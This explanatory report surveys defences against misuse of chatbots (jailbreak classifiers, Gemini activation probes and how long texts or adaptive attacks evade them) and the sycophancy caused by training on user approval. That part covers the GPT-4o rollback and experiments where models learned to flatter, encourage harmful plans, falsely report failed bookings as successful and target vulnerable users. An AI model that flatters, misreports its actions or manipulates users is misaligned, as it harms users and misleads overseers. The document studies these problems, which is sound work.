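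A handful of examples is too few to train a classifier well, so the researchers had a language model write many variations on each observed attack, a technique they call jailbreak proliferation. If someone gets past the safeguards by presenting a request as a scene in a play, for example, the model can write similar scenes with other characters and other forbidden requests. The researchers used these variations to train a classifier that screens users' requests, a method called Guard Fine-tuning.

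The RapidResponseBench benchmark tests defences both on the kinds of jailbreak they have adapted to and on unfamiliar ones. Guard Fine-tuning substantially reduced the success of both kinds, and the system refused only modestly more harmless requests. Proliferation was important for protecting against new attacks when there were few examples. Anthropic helped fund the work, but the attacks, defences and test code are public, so outsiders can repeat the experiment. They can't do this with the classifiers Anthropic built after the extortion case and GTG-1002.

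The results are encouraging, but they apply only after a company has recognised an attack. The researchers listed real-time jailbreak detection as a subject for further work. GTG-1002 used Claude until the group's sustained activity stood out, and a faster way to train classifiers would not have revealed that activity sooner.

The method also works better against attacks with a recognisable trick, such as a jailbreak in the form of a play, because variations on the trick are useful training examples. GTG-1002's small tasks looked like ordinary security work, so variations on them would mostly be requests that a legitimate tester might make. A classifier trained to block them would produce many false positives. Account-level monitoring or a tool like Clio suits this kind of attack better.

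### What a classifier meets in real use

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how Google dealt with some of these problems in its own model. They used activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, because running a second language model over every request can be very expensive. A probe is a small classifier that runs on the numbers a language model already computes internally as it processes a text, so it adds very little computation.

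Since a classifier can do badly on text unlike its training data, the researchers measured errors on several kinds of input:

| Harmless input that the probe should pass | Harmful input that it should catch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests unrelated to cyberattacks | Short attack requests |
| Short requests that are easily mistaken for attacks | Known jailbreaks |
| Conversations of several turns that are easily mistaken for attacks | Attacks spread over several turns |
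| Very long texts from ordinary use | Attacks inside very long texts |
| | Jailbreaks from an automated search for weaknesses |

They trained the probes on only some of these and kept the very long texts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks for the final test. When choosing the flagging threshold, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary requests, which make up most of the traffic.

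The probes were particularly weak on long texts. Suppose a probe gives each token, or piece of text, a score and flags the text if the average score is above zero. Ten tokens from an attack score 4 each, and every harmless token scores −1. If the attack tokens appear in a text of 20 tokens, the average is 1.5, and the probe flags it. If the attacker hides the same ten tokens in a text of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.995, and the probe misses the attack.

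One of Google's new designs, MultiMax, uses the highest score instead of an average. In the example, that score is 4 in both texts, so length no longer hides the attack. MultiMax did better on long texts than earlier designs, although the researchers trained it only on short ones. Training on long texts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

They also combined a probe with a larger model. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the cases in between:

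- If the score is at or below τ₁, the request passes.
- If it lies between τ₁ and τ₂, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.
- If it is at or above τ₂, the system flags the request.

One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. When the system sent 8% of requests to Flash, it had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a small classifier selects text for Safety Reasoner.

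Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the request in response to the defence. Developers can retrain the classifier after each observed attack, but attackers can then adapt to the retrained version as well. The probes also monitor only what users send, and the paper leaves monitoring the model's answers to later work.

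### What happens after a ban

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts. The table combines the figures in Anthropic (2026) with those from the February 2025 and August 2025 editions and adds the share of appeals that succeeded.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
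| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic does not publish a separate figure for cyber misuse. Its ban totals cover every kind of violation and count only the users it caught. Bans doubled in late 2025, which may reflect more misuse or better detection. The scope may also have changed, because the August 2025 edition mentions only breaches of the usage policy, while the next one also mentions the terms of service and the rules on supported countries.

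Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In late 2025 it overturned about 0.12% of all bans, which would be the error rate if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the rate would be 3.3%, or about 47,000 accounts in six months. The true rate could fall outside this range because Anthropic judges the appeals itself. OpenAI's accounts of its own moderation include no such figures.

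Bans also have limits. A banned user can open another account, although Anthropic has forbidden this since at least June 2024. The user can instead switch to another company's model or download one with public weights. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so it would not notice either move. It has published no estimate of how many banned attackers carry on elsewhere.

GTG-1002 could probably have used another model instead of Claude, though the campaign might have gone worse with a less capable one. The group relied mainly on freely available security tools, and its own software mostly connected them to Claude. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, and publicly available software reproduced much of it.

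A ban also doesn't remove attackers from networks they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Closing the group's accounts could not revoke that access, but warning the victims gave them a chance to shut the intruders out. Sharing technical indicators can also help, because other companies can then look for the same people among their own users.

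How much harm a ban prevents depends on how much Claude was helping. Anthropic calls this help "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The share of the work that a model does is a poor measure of uplift. People still directed the work closely in the 2025 extortion case, whereas AI agents did nearly all of it in one data theft described in 2026, but that difference alone doesn't show which operation involved more uplift. A skilled group might have broken into the same networks without Claude, only more slowly, while an unskilled person might not have managed it at all. Measuring uplift requires knowing what the same attackers would have achieved without Claude.

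Independent evidence that models help attackers is hard to find in published work. Kramár and colleagues state that leading models can already significantly increase what attackers can do, but the source they cite is Anthropic. Readers also can't use Anthropic's reports to infer how common AI-assisted attacks are, because the company selects the most notable and novel cases.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, and that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Anthropic would have reported the same result if its monitoring had missed them.

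## GPT-4o in April 2025: user approval as a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI had given user ratings a larger role in training, and users liked answers that agreed with them. These users were sincere, unlike the attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases, who lied to Claude about what they were doing.

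OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

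The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The software developer Simon Willison cited a Reddit example in which a user described a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000.

Willison also published leaked wording from the system prompt before and after the Sunday change. The old version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem, which it attributed to training.

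### Combining reward signals

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each one, it fine-tuned the model on good sample answers and then used reinforcement learning with reward signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users liked the answer.

A simple way to combine such signals is a weighted sum. For a prompt x and an answer y, the total reward is:

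R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight the company gives it. OpenAI said that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it did not publish the weights or its formula.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

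An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman asks ChatGPT whether to put her savings into a café, and her budget leaves out the rent. A candid answer points this out, while a flattering one calls the plan inspired. Suppose that training uses only two signals. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The user-feedback signal, which predicts ratings, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are:

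- Candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- Flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The answers tie at w = 0.375. Training favours the candid answer below that weight and the flattering one above it. A small change in the weight can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if users' ratings stay the same.

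Two changes can also combine to make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one, even when neither change would do so alone. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Suppose two adjustments each move 0.2 of the weight to signals that favour flattery by the same amount. The candid answer still scores higher with either adjustment alone (0.72 to 0.58), but lower with both (0.64 to 0.66).

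Users also rate advice too early to know how it turns out. The woman may click thumbs-up today and discover the missing rent months later, without her rating changing. OpenAI said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed. It reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal, so its account does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. (Other researchers have studied the same mechanism in controlled experiments.)

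### Why the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally showed good results. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but OpenAI later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and employees had been discussing the risk for some time.

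Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, however, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

The last check was an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. If the company assigns people at random to two large groups, a difference between the groups probably comes from the model, so the test is strong evidence about whatever the company measures. OpenAI measured ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the update.

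But OpenAI had also trained the update on ratings, so the A/B test could not reveal a fault in the ratings. The café owner's approval would count in favour of flattery in both training and the test.

OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' unease. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that gives a harsher account. The update, known inside the company as "HH", did well in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers put engagement first. If this is right, the testers correctly identified the fault, and the failure was the decision to overrule them. OpenAI's account includes neither the A/B results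 nor the testers' comments, so outsiders cannot use it to check which version is right.

An A/B test can also miss a rare harm, even when the company measures the right thing. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000 and the new one does so twice as often. In a test with 50,000 conversations for each, the company would expect 5 dangerous answers from the old model and 10 from the new. If the two models were equally safe, chance would still divide 15 dangerous answers at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports A/B measurements of harmful responses in sensitive conversations and notes that the error bars are wide because such responses are very rare and the tests are fairly small.

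The incident partly supports OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, because within days real use exposed a fault that its tests had missed, and OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone. But users' approval had helped to cause the fault and to get the update released. Ratings and return visits were favourable, while people who read the answers critically recognised the flattery and posted examples publicly.

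The sudden change and absurd flattery probably helped prompt complaints. People are less likely to complain about a fault that grows slowly and that they enjoy. The Decoder notes that the restored version, from March, also had sycophancy problems. By then, Sam Altman was already receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before. Real-world use had not led OpenAI to withdraw that version, and the company went back to it in April.

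### What OpenAI promised and what it published

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly and A/B tests looked good.
- It would test for sycophancy before release and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
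- It would give more weight to employees' hands-on testing.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before general release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several default personalities. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix. Research suggested that small interventions might help, but that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

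OpenAI did change its training for GPT-5, which it released that August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to edit but affect a model's answers less than further training does. The company therefore scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the café example, suppose the candid answer has a sycophancy score of 0.1 and the flattering one 0.6, and OpenAI subtracts 0.2 times this score from the total reward. Even with a weight of 0.4 on user feedback, the candid answer now gets the higher reward, 0.62 compared with 0.54.

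On an offline test of sycophancy where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also examined a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with the faster GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This was a much better use of an A/B test than in April because OpenAI measured sycophancy directly instead of asking only whether people liked the model.

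OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. It also did not say whether the final tests used a different grader from the one in training. If the grader was the same, GPT-5 might have learned to avoid the sycophancy that grader detects while keeping subtler forms. Anthropic later published an absolute rate for Claude, which Willison quotes. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

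The later OpenAI documents make it hard to follow the trend. Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a sycophancy score, and the safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention sycophancy. OpenAI now regularly tests for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, but this is a different problem, because a model can flatter a user's business plan without encouraging emotional reliance.

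There is clearer evidence that OpenAI has acted on its promise to announce small updates. Its release notes for January 2026 include a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt that made the model's default personality more conversational. In April 2025, the company had expected a far more consequential update to have subtle effects, so it did not proactively announce it.

### Independent tests of later models

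Outside researchers have also found less sycophancy in OpenAI's newer models, though most of these tests concern delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, where agreement is especially dangerous. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. GPT-5 disagreed with users more often and was less sycophantic, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

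The study also found that the same models behaved very differently in ChatGPT and through the API. Researchers usually test through the API, so their results may not describe what people encounter in the app.

*DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often models showed particular behaviours associated with delusions. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, provides a useful comparison:

| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
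|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 64.3% | 88.6% | 61.7% |
| Dismissing counterevidence | 0.8% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Misrepresenting its own abilities | 26.6% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Endorsing a delusion | 18.5% | 36.7% | 1.2% |

GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on all four measures. GPT-5.4 affirmed users about as often as GPT-4 Turbo but almost never endorsed their delusions. This suggests that a model can encourage users without agreeing with everything they say. The three models differ in many other ways, however, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of user ratings.

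Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London used much longer conversations in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), because a model may become more agreeable as a conversation goes on. They compared the models' answers at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini showed the highest risk, as 404 Media reported, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the lowest. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on an October 2026 report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

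These results are fairly strong evidence of improvement, since several groups reached them with different methods. They are weaker evidence about ordinary flattery, such as excessive praise for a café plan, which affects many more conversations.

### The dispute over GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users objected. Some found GPT-4o more personable and human, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic, according to the data company Surge AI. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers only.

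OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. In an announcement reproduced in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported, without giving figures, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The user who started the thread complained that the model had started adding "Great question!" to its answers.

Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. According to The Decoder, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October. GPT-5 was not connecting well enough with users, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

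The tests for emotional reliance suggest OpenAI had reason to be careful about a warmer tone. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.986, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, scored 0.945 in OpenAI's November addendum. A/B tests also pointed to a decline, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating. The decline was small, and the August version of GPT-5 Instant had scored only 0.688. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992 in OpenAI's later system card, so a friendlier style does not have to lead to more dependence.

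In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API.

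The 0.1% figure is weak evidence that few people wanted GPT-4o. Only subscribers had regained access in August, and they had to select the model themselves, so the figure partly reflects how hard it was to reach. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, even 0.1% is hundreds of thousands. The protests, in contrast, can overstate demand, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to join them.

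Demand for GPT-4o was evidence that people valued it, and OpenAI learned something from that demand about creative work and conversational style that its tests had missed. But a writer who had lost a useful collaborator might make the same complaint as someone who had lost a chatbot that always took their side. OpenAI could not tell them apart by counting requests, and would have needed to know what people used the model for and how it affected them.

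A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that people may prefer a chatbot that makes them behave worse. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes its experiments with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and wanted to use it again, so an A/B test that counted return visits would tend to favour it.

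A company could learn more by asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped. OpenAI promised in 2025 to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but its system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant report no such measure. Even long-term satisfaction would not measure harm to other people, such as a friend to whom the user never apologizes.

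## What models learn when users' approval is the reward

OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery partly to user ratings but reported no experiment that isolated their effect. Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models learned to lie to these users and to encourage their self-destructive plans.

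### Four simulated services

The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which a user might reward a bad answer:

| Service | Situation | Why the ratings mislead | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to gamble, steal or take drugs | The user likes encouragement | To encourage the plan |
| Booking | The booking system returns an error that the user can't see | The user dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
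| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | A user who tries it enjoys it and gives higher ratings afterwards | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | The user likes agreement | To agree, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations, enough to avoid repeating any during training. The model being trained was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these situations.

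Another copy of Llama usually played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. (GPT-4o-mini did this for the advice service, where Llama's ratings were not realistic enough.) The researchers used the probability p(k) that the simulated user assigned to each rating k:

reward = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

If the simulated user gives a 70% chance to a rating of 8 and a 30% chance to a rating of 5, the reward is 7.1. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations would give ten of each. They trained the model on these using KTO, the method also used in the feedback-poisoning experiments, and then collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

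Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan "clever" and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. After a failed flight booking, a model might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The same trend appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters.

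Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool consistently failed, and risky choices in the advice service turned out well. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce manipulation if users reward it, but they don't show how many real users would.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is implausible for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who preferred encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. They also gave the model a description of each user, similar to the memory a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations. These descriptions presented gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

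Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

Some invented ratings show why an average hides this. Suppose that ordinary users rate sound advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate them 4 and 9. The model can then behave in three ways:

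| Behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 | 0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 | 100% |
| Encouragement only for vulnerable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 | 2% |

Targeting vulnerable users with harmful answers earns the highest average reward, so training favours it. A company tracking that average would see a slight improvement of 0.10 over sound advice for everyone, even though the rate of harmful answers to vulnerable users had risen from 0% to 100%. If one in 20 of the product's conversations resembles therapy, only 0.1% of all answers are harmful, so a random sample could easily miss them.

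Under the same ratings, if q is the probability that a user is vulnerable, encouragement earns 9q + 2(1 − q) on average and sound advice earns 4q + 8(1 − q), so encouragement earns more when q is above about 0.55. Without any information about the user, q is 0.02, and the model does best by giving everyone sound advice. When a cue raises q above 0.55, manipulation earns more, and the good ratings other users give sound advice do little to discourage it because those users lack the cue.

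A model can use almost any cue to learn which users are gameable. In a further test, half of the users were gameable, and their descriptions differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful plans when the user liked red and to behave well when the user liked blue. When the openings were identical, it had to work out who was gameable during a longer conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

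Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Personalisation removes this protection because the details that help a chatbot suit a user's tastes can also reveal the user's weaknesses.

### Remedies that helped and remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy service hardly fell.

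They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale on which any score above 2 led to removal. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best for every service.

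In the booking service, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking, which also let it avoid admitting failure. A user falsely told that a booking succeeded will eventually find out, but one persuaded not to travel may never suspect anything. This happened even though the researchers had told the judge that users could not see booking errors and had given hiding errors as an example of deception.

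The filter failed for different reasons in different services. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the blatant cases, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking and advice, the judge often missed the subtle steering.

Standard benchmarks were little help in detecting the harmful behavior. Scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often hardly changed, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers. When 2% of the simulated therapy users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The additional safety training improved the models' scores, but the models kept encouraging harmful plans. This is worse than if the training had no effect, because a company might release a model based on its better scores.

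The benchmarks mostly lacked the situations and cues that triggered the behaviour. A judge model could detect the blatant therapy cases when it read conversations like those in training. But only the developer has those conversations, so an outside tester would have to guess which users to imitate.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked about taking a little to get through his shifts. If he was described as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job. If he was described as open to other ways of managing stress, the model advised him not to relapse. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is poor evidence of intent, but it does suggest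 that asking a model to explain itself would not have exposed the problem.

### Disempowerment in real conversations with Claude

A related pattern appears with real rather than simulated users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

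A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user. They graded it as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, Claude might leave a mistaken statistic uncorrected in a mild case. In a moderate case, it supports a questionable belief, and in a severe one, it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

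The researchers used Clio's methods to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on fixed scales. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Haiku's filtering also removed slightly more than 10% of the moderate and severe cases in a validation set, so the true rates may be a little higher than reported.

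The table gives the rates in the sample. The middle column is the number of conversations the researchers grouped to study patterns, divided by 1.5 million.

| Kind of potential | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that the harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments left to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.5% | None found |
| Decisions and actions left to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

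Severe distortion of beliefs occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in software development, at under 1%. Because software made up about 40% of use, an average over all conversations understates the risk where it is concentrated, much as it did with the simulated therapy users.

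Claude rarely forced its views on people. Users typically asked it to judge a partner's character or write a message to an ex, and accepted what it wrote. Some later regretted sending a message and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The last column of the table counts only conversations with evidence of such regret, or with signs that someone had acted on a false belief. This count probably understates the harm, because people may regret a decision without returning to tell Claude.

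The researchers tracked the trend over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a change caused only by new models should have been more sudden.

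People also began to discuss high-risk subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have sent fewer complaints about bad code as Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. The study can't separate these explanations.

### What the high ratings can and cannot show

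Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users also gave above-average ratings when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, but below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Ratings can therefore reflect harms that users notice, but people who have come to believe something false may be pleased with the conversation that convinced them.

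The correlation cannot establish that training on ratings taught Claude this behaviour. Users rated the answers after Claude gave them, and users who want a ready-made message may be easier to please. Suppose 100 people ask Claude to write a break-up message and 90 approve of the result, while another 100 want help thinking the decision through and 70 approve. The ready-made messages then have the higher approval rate. But if the first 100 would have been just as happy with questions about what they wanted to say, their ratings would give no reason to prefer writing the message for them.

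To find out, a company would need to show similar users different answers to the same request. Sharma and colleagues had no such comparison, and each rating applied to a whole conversation rather than a single answer. But they found the same pattern across subjects, so the difference is unlikely to have come only from some subjects, such as relationships, getting better ratings than others, such as programming.

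They also tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of those answers. As the sets grew, disempowering answers should have become more common if the preference model favoured them and rarer if it discouraged them, but the rate changed little. This is some evidence against the simple claim that Anthropic's training rewards disempowerment, although the model that graded the answers was inconsistent and the prompts did not represent ordinary use.

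### Meta's experiment with real approval

Meta ran a more direct test on its own chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would give an answer a "Love Reaction", a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of answers got one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million examples they used, to give the reward model enough hearts to learn from.

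They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, users gave hearts 9.7% more often when the weight was 0.1 and 28% more often when it was 0.3. If the original rate was 0.1%, a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers.

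People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, so Meta could predict before release whether users would like a new version more.

But the extra weight on hearts lowered the safety score at both weights, and the helpfulness score fell more as the weight rose. The answers became more "positive and bubbly", and strong optimisation led the model to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalised proper refusals, which users seldom rewarded with a heart. Removing such examples from the data helped only marginally, so Meta relied on the separate safety score to counteract this. Han and colleagues state in their introduction that the gains came while "maintaining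 helpfulness and safety", which overstates their results. They considered the lower weight a good compromise because it reduced helpfulness only slightly.

Because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the test is much better evidence of cause and effect than the ratings of Claude. It shows that training on real approval can change a chatbot's tone and lower its scores on other goals, but not that it leads to the deception Williams and colleagues found. A higher average rate of hearts also couldn't show whether the model treated a small group of users differently. Hearts were especially common in personal writing and conversations about bonding with the AI, so those would be sensible places to look.

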